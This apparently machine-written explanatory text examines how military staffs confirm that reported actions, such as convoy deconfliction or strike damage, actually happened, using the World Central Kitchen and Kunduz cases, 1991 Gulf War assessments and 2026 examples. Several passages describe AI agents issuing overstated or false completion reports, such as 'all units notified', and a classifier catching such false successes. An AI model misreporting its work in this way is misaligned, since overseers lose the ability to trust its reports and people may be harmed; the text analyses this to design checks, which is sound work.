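The release log and the beacons are not independent sources, because both depend on satellite navigation and an enemy who interferes with it could shift both positions. The video is a better check because the officer can recognise the clinic's roof in it.

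The nurse's count is the most valuable item. A tired person may say yes to "Did you get all 120?", so it is better to ask the nurse to count the packs and read out the number printed inside each lid. If the agent has never had those numbers, a correct answer shows that someone opened the crates. The reply should go straight to the officer, because an agent relaying it could shorten "78 intact, third crate missing" to "received".

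Recipients can be wrong or dishonest too. A unit that is short of ammunition may report less than it received to get more, while a storekeeper who sells supplies may confirm every delivery. Occasional unannounced stock counts would catch some of this.

The clinic is 22 packs short, so one more crate would cover the shortfall. The officer should treat the decision to send one as separate from the search for the missing crate. Losing insulin mainly harms the patients who needed it, but if the crate had held grenades, finding out who took it would be more urgent than replacing it.

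### What a deconfliction measure changes

A deconfliction measure works only if the people who might fire know what to avoid and then avoid it. For example, if a liaison officer wants an artillery battery to avoid an aid convoy, the battery has to know about the convoy and not fire on it.

1. The officer sends the route and the times.
2. Someone at the battery's headquarters receives and opens the message. An automatic receipt shows only that a computer accepted it.
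3. Someone enters the restriction in the system that the gun crew uses to check targets. One wrong digit can protect the wrong road.
4. The crew on duty understands which vehicles the restriction covers and what it forbids.
5. All of this is still true when the crew is about to fire. The convoy may have changed its route, or a new crew may have taken over.

An agent that reports "all units notified" has usually confirmed only the first link, and perhaps part of the second. If each of the five links independently holds 95% of the time, all five hold only 77% of the time.

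Several units may also be able to fire on the same road. Delivering nine crates out of ten is mostly a success, but if notice of a convoy reaches only nine crews out of ten, the tenth may attack it. If each of ten crews independently has a 95% chance of knowing about the convoy, the chance that all ten know is about 60%.

A safe arrival is poor evidence that the measure worked. Suppose no crew has heard of the convoys, and an uninformed crew attacks one trip in 100. Twenty trips in a row would still pass safely 82% of the time. An observer who starts 50% sure that the notices are reaching crews should be only about 55% sure after 20 safe trips. Confirmation therefore has to come before the convoy enters the danger area.

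Staff could test the third link directly by entering a point on the convoy's route as a target in a practice mode that can't release a weapon. If the crew's software raised no warning, the restriction would be missing or in the wrong place. This proposed test would check the software but not whether the crew heeds the warning.

### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli strikes in Gaza killed seven people working with the aid group World Central Kitchen. Australia, which lost a citizen, sent Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to examine Israel's response. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) published his findings in *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024).

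World Central Kitchen said that its movements "were known by everybody at the IDF", the Israel Defense Forces, and it had good reason to believe this. Its requests to the Israeli liaison office used an agreed template that listed the vehicles, route and people, with photographs. The office translated the approved details and passed them to Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza. That day, a senior Israeli commander was also at the jetty where the convoy was to collect food that had arrived by sea.

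The crew of the drone that watched the convoy didn't have those details. Southern Command's order for the operation dealt mainly with the jetty, and the vehicle movements were in an annex sent separately some hours later. The Israeli investigation concluded that the details never got from the higher levels of Southern Command to the brigade and the drone operator. Binskin is less specific, citing a failure to fully distribute the order and annex, to read them, or both.

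A log of opened messages would show if an annex never arrived, but not if somebody opened it and ignored it. Asking the drone operator a question such as "Which vehicles are escorting the aid trucks tonight?" would have exposed either failure, as well as a notice that was too vague. The brigade knew it was watching an aid convoy, but its staff were certain that the white escort vehicles belonged to Hamas.

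The staff became suspicious when a local guard on one of the trucks fired into the air. The brigade asked the liaison office about armed men, and the office tried to call the convoy but couldn't get through. It eventually reached World Central Kitchen's headquarters in the United States, which sent a WhatsApp message to a colleague who had gone ahead to the warehouse. The colleague replied that the guards had "fake guns". DFAT's report can't establish the exact times, but the brigade seems to have hit the first vehicle before the liaison office had finished answering its question.

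Other safeguards also failed. The drone operators could not see the logos on the vehicles' roofs in the dark. A strike in that area needed the division commander's approval, and higher command had refused permission to attack the escort vehicles beside the warehouse. The division commander then ordered no more strikes around aid convoys that night. When the vehicles drove away, the brigade's staff decided the situation had changed and they could attack. Strikes hit three vehicles in about four minutes, with no fresh identification before the second and third, which Israel's investigators called a violation of its rules.

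Given this record, a better notice alone might not have saved the convoy. Staff who are sure they see Hamas may disregard a plan that describes aid workers. The plan was also out of date, since it included no armed guards and the trucks did not take the approved route. The head of the Israeli investigation said the route played no part because nobody noticed the difference until later. The guards mattered a great deal, and inspecting the convoy where they boarded, before it left, might have found their weapons.

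Binskin had no investigative powers. He watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound, but his account of what the brigade knew comes largely from the Israeli military. World Central Kitchen wanted an impartial international investigation. The finding that the annex did not reach the brigade is plausible and fits the video, but nobody outside the Israeli military with the power to demand records has tested it.

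Israel responded partly by setting up a joint cell where its officers meet aid groups daily and weekly. These meetings should help with the first two links, but they can't confirm what a drone operator knows at 23:00. Binskin also proposes reliable live communication between aid groups and the liaison office, markers that are visible at night, and live vehicle positions for the Israeli military. These measures come closer to confirming it, but he acknowledges that they would take a high degree of trust. When World Central Kitchen resumed work on 29 April, it said it had no confirmation of any changes.

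### The Kunduz hospital

The notice got further along the chain at Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital that Doctors Without Borders (MSF) ran in the city. The attack killed 42 people, including 14 MSF staff, according to Doctors Without Borders (2016).

Four days earlier, the organisation had emailed the hospital's coordinates to US and Afghan officials. According to its statement in *Afghan hospital attack* (2015), US officials confirmed receipt and assured it that they had passed the coordinates to the appropriate parties.

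Those assurances appear to have been accurate. US Central Command (CENTCOM) found that the coordinates were correct and that the hospital was properly listed in the military's no-strike database. But CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* reports that the aircrew had no ready access to that database during the attack. According to a US military statement in The Guardian's *Kunduz hospital attack* (2015), the aircraft had also lost its electronic communications, and US forces lacked a single system for checking proposed targets against a no-strike list.

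The US military described these failures as contributing factors rather than the cause. The crew believed it was firing on a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. Even with the list on board, the crew might have looked up the intended building, found no restriction there, and fired on the hospital anyway. A more useful check would compare the coordinates where the gun is aimed with the list.

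General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said at a press conference in November 2015 that the crew had sent its headquarters the coordinates of its target, which were the hospital's, about a minute before firing. The headquarters had access to the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. A simple program could have checked the coordinates against the list almost instantly, and the result would not have depended on what the crew thought it was seeing.

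Warnings from the hospital then took too long to reach the crew. The gunship began firing at about 02:08, and from 02:19 hospital staff were telling US officials that the hospital was under attack. Their warnings went through several levels of command before the ground commander realised which building the gunship was hitting. He stopped the attack at about 02:38.

The US military changed its procedures afterwards. According to CENTCOM (2016), it verified the coordinates of medical sites, began loading no-strike data onto aircraft in advance, and gave Doctors Without Borders direct contact details for the command centre. Loading the no-strike list in advance helps when the radio link fails. But the aircraft's copy won't include a clinic that opens after take-off, so someone on the ground still has to check the crew's aim point against the latest version.

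### Friendly fire and the Minab school in 2026

Friendly fire has caused several losses in the 2026 war with Iran, but the public findings don't yet show what failed. On 1 March, US Eastern time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and reports that all six crew members survived. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which an unnamed US official instead blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

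The difference matters for preventing a repeat. Investigators would look at what the operators saw on their displays if a missile battery fired, and at the pilot's radar, radio calls and orders if a pilot fired.

Another American fighter, an F-16, went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Because both aircraft were American, a failure to share data between allies can't be the whole explanation. The finding doesn't establish whether the other crew lacked a warning, misread one or ignored it.

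The strike on the Minab school may be a clearer example of a broken third link, although the evidence is second-hand. In June, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the military's investigation, that a US analyst had identified the site as a school in 2019 and recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the database the Pentagon uses to prepare strikes. This account comes from *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), a forum repost of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the military had the correct information for seven years in a place where strike planners wouldn't see it.

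Other accounts emphasise different causes. RUSI attributes the strike to faulty historical data and calls this a human error, not a machine error. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation that also lists staffing cuts and overreliance on AI among the causes. These explanations are compatible, since people can rely too much on software that uses old data. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released its review in September. Until it does, the unconnected database is a good lead but not an established cause.

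### An acceptance rule for a protected convoy

Bagshaw's *Reducing the humanitarian impact of the use of explosive weapons*, a 2017 compilation of military practice for the UN's humanitarian office, recommends that forces presume civilians are present wherever there are signs of habitation, and that they not fire if they can't assess the risk. The proposed rule below applies the same default for uncertain cases to an AI agent's report that a convoy is protected. Its times and distances are invented.

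Four aid trucks are to leave at 14:00 on an 18-kilometre road and arrive at 15:00. The agent sends their route to the units that could fire there, and reports at 13:15 that deconfliction is complete. The convoy may leave only after a deconfliction officer has taken these steps:

1. **List the shooters.** The officer, not the agent, lists every unit that can fire on the road. If a unit is missing from the list, none of the later checks will reveal it.
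2. **Query their displays.** Software that the agent can't edit reads the restriction from each unit's own targeting display and compares it with the convoy's current plan.
3. **Get a human confirmation.** The officer calls each unit and asks the person who controls its fire to describe the convoy and the restriction from memory. "Yes, we have it" doesn't count.
4. **Set an expiry time.** A confirmation lasts for an hour, and ends sooner if the crew changes shift or the convoy changes its plan.
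5. **Hold if anything is unknown.** Before departure, the trucks wait. Once they are on the road, all units stop firing within a kilometre of it until the officer has restored the missing confirmation.

The afternoon might then go like this:

| Time | What the officer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 13:20 | The battery and the helicopter unit display the current route. The drone squadron displays yesterday's, over a bridge that has since closed. | The convoy waits |
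| 13:32 | The squadron has loaded the current route, and a second query confirms it. | The convoy waits for the calls |
| 13:40 | The drone and helicopter crews describe the trucks and the road correctly. The battery doesn't answer. | The convoy waits |
| 13:51 | The battery commander describes them correctly. A check at the gate finds four trucks and no weapons, as in the plan. | The convoy leaves at 14:00 |
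| 14:25 | A new drone crew takes over, and its commander has not heard of the convoy. | All units hold fire near the road |
| 14:31 | The new crew has read the restriction and describes it correctly. The officer also renews the other two confirmations. | The hold ends |
| 14:50 | One truck breaks down, so the convoy will arrive late. | All units hold fire until they have confirmed the new plan |
| 15:35 | The drivers and the clinic separately report that all four trucks have arrived. | The restriction ends |

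The agent's 13:15 report was wrong about one of the three units, and the error would not have appeared in a log of sent messages. At 14:25, a confirmation that had been valid for most of an hour stopped being valid because different people took over the controls.

Only the confirmations expire automatically. The restriction should stay in place until someone confirms that the trucks are off the road. If it had ended at 15:00, when the convoy was due, the trucks would have lost their protection while one was broken down on the road.

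The hold also changes after departure. Stopping the trucks at the gate is usually the safe choice, but stopping them on an open road could make them an easier target. The units therefore hold their fire while the convoy keeps moving or goes to an agreed shelter. An aid group can't order an artillery battery to hold fire, so the commander has to approve the hold before the trucks leave.

With 40 convoys a day, three units to call for each, and three minutes a call, the first round of phone calls alone would take six hours. Software could query the displays continuously, which would leave the officer free to make the calls. It could not replace the calls, because a correct display doesn't show that anyone has looked at it.

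The most serious objection is that an enemy could drive beside the convoy and shoot from behind it. Troops under attack will defend themselves, and they would soon abandon a rule that forbade it. The rule could allow an exception when someone is firing on them from the road, provided that the crew identifies each vehicle separately before attacking it. A gunman in one vehicle would not justify a strike on the next. If the crew only suspected a threat, it would have to keep holding fire while the liaison office tried to reach the convoy.

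## What waiting for confirmation costs

In the convoy example, the officer took 36 minutes to confirm the agent's report, and the trucks still left on time because the schedule allowed for the checks. After a strike, there is often no spare time. The enemy may already be repairing the damage while troops wait in the open for an answer. Confirmation latency, the time between a completion report and enough evidence to accept or reject it, is then harmful, and someone has to judge whether the evidence justifies the wait.

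### Where the time goes

Confirmation latency has five parts. The table uses invented times to divide up the night of the power station strike, assuming that the agent reports completion at 01:05.

| Part | What happens | Ends at | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor arrival | Two drones reach the headquarters and film it, one after the other | 02:10 | 65 |
| Transmission | The recordings reach an analyst | 02:15 | 5 |
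| Interpretation | The analyst counts lights and running generators | 02:30 | 15 |
| Fusion | The officer traces each item to its origin and combines them | 02:40 | 10 |
| Decision | The officer accepts, holds or rejects the report | 02:45 | 5 |

Most of the 100 minutes is spent waiting for the drones. A data link twice as fast would save two or three minutes. Having a drone in place by 01:15 would save 25 minutes at most, because the written test requires two passes at least half an hour apart.

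Sometimes the evidence exists but the people who need it can't see it. *Battle Damage Assessment: The Ground Truth* (Diehl and Sloan, 2005) describes a Pentagon programme that tested damage assessment in exercises in South Korea. Its observers noted delays of up to four hours before assessments appeared on the command's internal website. In the 2002 exercise, pilots' mission reports piled up for 24 hours because the simulation and the users' databases used different versions of the same message format. If the drone recordings took four hours to reach the analyst, they would arrive at 06:10, long after the ground attack was due to start.

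AI has shortened some transmission times. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving Air Force officer, cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That helps a pilot whom a missile battery has just detected. But evidence of a strike's result has to come back from the target, and software can't shorten the flight of a drone sent to collect it.

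### Shooting twice or looking first

Glazebrook and Washburn's *Shoot-Look-Shoot* (2004) reviews the mathematics of deciding when to look at a target before shooting again. It starts with a weapon that destroys its target 90% of the time. If a crew fires two shots at once, the chance of destroying the target is 99%, because both shots fail only 1% of the time. If the crew fires once, looks, and fires again only when the target has survived, the chance is also 99%, but the crew uses an average of 1.1 rounds instead of two, because it needs the second round in only one case out of ten.

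This assumes the look is always right. Suppose instead that an observer recognises 95% of destroyed targets as destroyed but also mistakes 10% of survivors for kills. Out of 1,000 targets, the first shot destroys 900 and leaves 100. The observer correctly calls for a second shot at 90 of the survivors, which destroys 81 of them, and needlessly calls for one at 45 wrecks. The crew destroys 981 targets (98.1%) with 1,135 rounds, or about 1.14 rounds per target. Of the 19 targets that survive, the observer has recorded 10 as destroyed.

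For any weapon and observer, let *p* be the chance that a shot destroys the target, *a* the chance that the observer recognises a kill, and *b* the chance that the observer mistakes a survivor for a kill. Then

chance of destroying the target = *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*) × *p*

average rounds = 1 + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*) + *p* × (1 − *a*)

*Probability models for battle damage assessment (simple shoot-look-shoot and beyond)* (Jacobs and Gaver, 1997) studies this trade between weapon quality and observation quality. For example, if the observer mistook half of all survivors for kills, the 98.1% would fall to 94.5%. If the weapon worked only half the time, the crew would need the second shot more often, so the original observer would save about half a round per target, compared with 0.86 for the better weapon.

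Delay changes the result more than error does. The last row of the table assumes that, for half of the second shots, the target drives away or the aircraft runs low on fuel before the shot can be taken.

| Method | Chance of destroying the target | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One shot | 90% | 1.00 |
| Two shots at once | 99% | 2.00 |
| One shot, a perfect look, a second shot if needed | 99% | 1.10 |
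| The same with the imperfect look | 98.1% | 1.14 |
| The same, but half of the second shots come too late | 94% | 1.07 |

The table also shows how many more rounds it takes to attack without waiting. With 1,000 targets and no time limit, firing two rounds at each would destroy nine more targets than the imperfect look and use 865 more rounds, or about 96 for each extra target destroyed. If waiting would make half of the second shots come too late, that figure drops to about 19. A commander might well use 19 extra rounds, or even 96, to stop a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city, but not to finish off an empty warehouse. The decision also has to account for the danger that each extra bomb poses to aircrew and to people near the target.

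Glazebrook and Washburn discuss an extreme case of the time limit, in which the targets are missiles flying at the defender's base. The defender should fire every remaining interceptor if there is time for only one more salvo. With time for several, it should hold some back so it doesn't waste them on missiles that the first salvo has already destroyed.

A look can also produce no answer. Glazebrook and Washburn describe a model by Manor and Kress in which the crew sometimes receives a confirmation after a kill but never receives a signal after a miss. Suppose 80% of kills are confirmed. Out of 100 shots with the 90% weapon, 90 destroy the target, and 18 of those kills go unconfirmed. The 10 misses also produce no signal, so the target is already destroyed in 18 of the 28 cases without confirmation, or 64%. A crew that fired again whenever confirmation was missing would usually hit a wreck,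 which is another reason a missing confirmation must not trigger a second strike.

All of these figures assume that shots fail independently. If two of the ten failures in every 100 came from wrong coordinates, a second shot at the same coordinates would fail too, and firing two shots at once would destroy the target about 97% of the time. Looking between shots helps with wrong coordinates only if the observer also checks that the building is the right one.

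### The look that came too late in 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces had plenty of aircraft to strike a target again but often lacked an assessment of what the first strike had done. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had assessed the damage at only 357 of the 862 strategic targets with usable strike records, or 41%. Analysts often assessed a target only after several strikes, when nobody could tell which bomb had done the damage.

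Commanders ordered repeat strikes to raise the chance of success. GAO concluded that the lack of timely assessment had led to "possibly unnecessary restrikes", with extra costs and risks. In its sample of 20 targets for the most advanced laser-guided bombs, crews dropped at least two bombs on every target and four on average. A laser-guided bomb cost more than $30,000 on average at the time. Some of the repeat bombs were surely needed, since clouds and smoke spoiled many attacks, but without an assessment between strikes no one can say how many.

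The planning cycle made late evidence even less useful. *Air Campaign Against the Iraqi Army in the Kuwaiti Theater of Operations* (Frostic, 1994), a RAND study for the Air Force, describes a campaign of more than 2,000 sorties a day that staff had to plan at least two days ahead. Planners would therefore write Wednesday's target list on Monday, before anyone had assessed Monday's strikes. An assessment that arrived on Tuesday could prevent a needless attack only if someone could still change the plan, although staff did have ways to redirect aircraft in flight.

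The Iraqi army in Kuwait was harder to assess than fixed buildings. Pilots' mission reports were "virtually useless" to planners, according to Frostic, and in pictures from guided weapons a near miss could look like a kill. The staff eventually credited a third of the kills A-10 pilots claimed, half of those F-111F and F-15E crews claimed with laser-guided bombs, and all of those that a photograph or a liaison officer confirmed. On 21 February, the CIA told the president that it could validate only an eighth of the kills the Army's headquarters claimed.

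Applying a discount is quick and may get the total roughly right, but a battalion can't use it to identify which of the tanks ahead still work.

In its interim report to Congress, *Conduct of the Persian Gulf Conflict* (1991), the Pentagon acknowledged difficulty with battle damage assessment and wrote that field commanders had wanted more reconnaissance and imagery. The main finding in its final report, as Diehl and Sloan quote it, was that assessment had been "slow and inadequate". The House Armed Services Committee called the assessment of air attacks on Iraqi tanks the intelligence community's greatest failure in the war, according to the *Roanoke Times* article *Report Says Air Attack Successes Overstated* (1993).

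Diehl and Sloan attribute the problems with damage assessment to the tempo and scale of the operation, which overwhelmed an improvised process. Frostic agrees that the staff invented the process during the war, but adds that the Army and Marine headquarters were responsible for assessing damage in Kuwait while the Air Force headquarters had most of the means to do it. GAO also faults the planners, who had apparently assumed that assessments would be faster and more complete. These accounts are compatible and suggest that more cameras alone would not have solved the problem.

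GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996) recommended that the Pentagon fix the timeliness, accuracy and capacity of damage assessment. GAO's entry tracking the recommendations marks this one as implemented, because the Pentagon had set up an organisation, written doctrine, improved training and found better ways to distribute results. The label covered only the steps taken, and the same entry records the Pentagon's admission that problems with timeliness and accuracy remained. According to Diehl and Sloan, when the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began a few years later, damage assessment again could not keep up with the pace of operations, and many of the people sent to do the work had no training in it.

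### Five hundred strikes a day

Harding's *AI at war in Iran* reports that the United States carried out 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of 500 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had turned processes that took hours or days into seconds. He was talking about analysing data to help leaders decide faster than the enemy, so his claim is not evidence that the results of strikes came back any sooner.

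There had been attacks on this scale before. In 1991, coalition aircraft flew about 40,000 air-to-ground sorties in 43 days, or about 930 a day. The two counts measure different things, since several sorties may attack one target, but they show that a staff could be overwhelmed long before it had AI. The new risk is that software speeds up choosing targets while checking them stays as slow as before.

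The longer each report stays open, the larger the backlog. Suppose 500 completion reports arrive every day and each takes two days to confirm. At any time, 500 × 2 = 1,000 reports will be open. If 5% of them are false, about 50 targets reported as destroyed are still working, and nobody knows which. The two days and the 5% are assumptions, not measurements from the war.

If we also assume that each report takes an analyst 20 minutes, 500 reports a day would take 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours. That is 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts with no breaks and no repeat checks. A report on a difficult target, such as a tunnel entrance, could take hours.

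Twenty-one analysts would not be enough in practice, because the number of strikes varies from day to day. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to The Washington Institute. A staff able to review 500 reports a day would have ended that day with more than 500 unreviewed, and would never have caught up if 500 new reports arrived every day after that.

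Queues grow long even before analysts are fully busy. In the simplest textbook model, one analyst handles reports that arrive at random. A new report waits an average of 20 minutes before the analyst starts on it if the analyst is busy half the time, and three hours if the analyst is busy 90% of the time. Waits are shorter when several analysts share a queue, but a commander who wants quick answers still has to pay for analysts who are sometimes idle.

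*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, who says the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Without such checks, he argues, a military can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse. Lewis may stress this subject because he has spent much of his career on it, but the arithmetic supports him.

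By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Iran was still attacking US forces in November. A military in that position gains little from finding targets even faster, and more from learning which of the targets it has already hit still work.

### When it is right not to wait

Waiting for confirmation can be the worse choice. A mobile launcher may drive into a tunnel within minutes. Troops who halt in a valley until someone confirms that a mortar is destroyed are easy to hit if the mortar still works.

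Confirmation also competes with other uses of the same sensors. Diehl and Sloan describe staff constantly arguing over whether drones should find tomorrow's targets or check today's. Critics of damage assessment told them that the sensors could do more good elsewhere, and that precision weapons are accurate enough to make a prediction acceptable. An estimated damage assessment is the approved form of such a prediction, within limits that the commander sets in advance. But the critics' argument is weakest for an agent's report, because a weapon's accuracy doesn't show whether the squadron received the order.

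Accepting a false report can also do harm. A surviving air defence battery can shoot down the next aircraft that fly past it, which may include slow tankers whose crews would not have taken the route if they had known the battery was still there.

False reports also corrupt the records that people use later. After the 1991 war, the Pentagon told Congress that 80% of the bombs from F-117 stealth aircraft had hit their targets. GAO found that about a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data. It estimated that a planned F-117 strike had a 41% to 60% chance of hitting its target, partly because only three quarters of the scheduled missions released a bomb. The Pentagon also reported a 98% success rate for Tomahawk missiles, but that figure measured successful launches, not hits. Both figures appeared in debates about which weapons to buy.

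An officer can extend the threshold for accepting a report to calculate how long a second source is worth waiting for. With one positive source, the officer is 91% confident that the blackout happened. In 69 such cases, 63 reports are true and 6 are false. A second independent source with the same error rates would support, on average, 56.7 of the true reports and 1.2 of the false ones.

In the ground attack, a needless hold counts as a loss of 1 unit and a false acceptance as a loss of 20. Holding with only one source gives an average loss of 0.91 units. With a second source, the officer accepts 1.2 false reports, a loss of 24 units, and holds back 6.3 true ones, a loss of 6.3. The average loss falls to 0.44. Waiting for the second source is therefore worthwhile if the delay adds a loss of less than about 0.47 units, roughly half the loss from a needless hold.

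| Later action | Average loss with one source | With a second source | Highest delay cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft tomorrow's target list | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Release the two aircraft | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Start the ground attack | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

One unit in each row is the harm of needlessly withholding that row's action, so the rows can't be added together. The zero in the first row is the most useful result. The officer would still believe the report enough to draft the list even if the second source contradicted the first, so checking the second source could not change the decision and does not justify any delay.

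### Ways to shorten the wait

The five methods below are proposals for agents' reports, although staffs already use some of them for other purposes.

Booking sensors in advance shortens the first part of the latency. US forces did something similar in 1991 with the Killer Scouts, pairs of fighters that patrolled a box 30 nautical miles on each side and directed other aircraft to targets in it. By mid-February, commanders had also asked them to assess damage. Pilots who had flown three or four missions over the same box could quickly notice what had changed. However, each pair could stay for only half an hour, so covering one box for four hours took six aircraft. The scouts also flew at 15,000 to 20,000 feet, and pilots told GAO that from high altitude they couldn't always tell a tank from a truck or see whether a target had already been hit.

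**Priority by consequence** means first checking the reports on which other people's safety depends. If 50 of the day's 500 reports are of this kind, confirming them takes about 17 analyst-hours. The other 450 can wait, as long as the records mark them as unconfirmed. The first group should include reports that could lead to civilian harm if they are wrong, which a staff that ranks by military value might put last.

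The best order for checking targets differs from the best order for shooting at them again. Glazebrook and Washburn prove that a crew with a fixed number of identical shots and equally valuable targets destroys the most by always firing at the target most likely to be intact. An assessment officer should instead check the targets where the result could change a decision. A target that is almost certainly intact may need a second strike, but another photograph of it would add little.

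Accepting reports provisionally, with an expiry time, limits how long an error can do harm, though it doesn't make the evidence arrive any sooner. At the 2026 tempo, if 5% of reports are false and every provisional acceptance expires after two days, about 50 false reports are in use at any time. Without expiry or correction, 275 would accumulate in 11 days.

The expiry time should depend on how fast the effect can disappear. A bridge with a missing span will still be impassable next week, but a dark headquarters may have a generator running within the hour. If the officer accepts the blackout at 02:45, the acceptance might end at 03:30 unless a new drone pass renews it. If it expires, the report goes back to "unknown", and the software warns everyone who relied on it.

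An expiry time on a provisional acceptance can fail in two ways. Busy staff may renew a hundred acceptances with one click, so the software should require evidence recorded since the last renewal. An expiry time also doesn't help once someone has taken an action that can't be reversed. Troops who crossed an open field because of a provisional acceptance are still on the far side when it expires, so an action like that needs the full evidence before it begins.

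**AI triage** uses software to decide which reports an analyst should open first. The word-counting classifier in Advani's study caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged 10% of the runs. If a military version did equally well on 500 reports, of which 25 were false, it would flag 50 and catch 18 of the false ones. It may well fall short of this, because the classifier did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. The lack of a flag is also very little evidence that a report is true, since seven of the 450 unflagged reports would be false.

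**Random audits**, the same spot checks that measure an agent's error rate, also catch false reports that no one had any reason to doubt.

The next table compares the workload of these methods, again with 500 reports a day, 25 of them false, and 20 minutes for each check. It assumes that every check gives the right answer, which makes all the methods look better than they are by the same amount.

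| Method | Reports checked | Analyst-hours | False reports found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 500 | 167 | 25 |
| Check the 50 with the gravest consequences | 50 | 17 | 2 or 3 |
| Check the 50 that software flags | 50 | 17 | 18, if it works as well as in Advani's test |
| Check 60 at random | 60 | 20 | 3 |

Checking by consequence finds few errors, but they are the ones that could get people killed. Triage finds the most errors for the effort, but it can't show which kinds of errors it misses, as a random audit can. Using all three would take about 53 analyst-hours a day, or seven people instead of 21, and would still leave some false reports in the records.

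Like the run of 59 true claims, 60 clean checks rule out failure rates much above 5%, but the rate could still be about 5%. At 500 reports a day, that would mean 25 false reports daily. To lower the limit to 1%, the staff would need about 300 clean checks, or five days of auditing 60 a day.

Some audits will also be inconclusive because cloud covers the target or the damage is underground. Those cases should stay in the results as unknowns.

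A good audit result gives the officer a better starting belief but does little to confirm any single report. Even if 95% of all reports are true, a particular one isn't 95% certain when the target is buried, the weather is bad or the enemy has a reason to turn off the lights. An audit of 60 reports out of 500 also leaves 88% of them unchecked. The officer advising on the 03:00 attack still needs someone to look at the headquarters.
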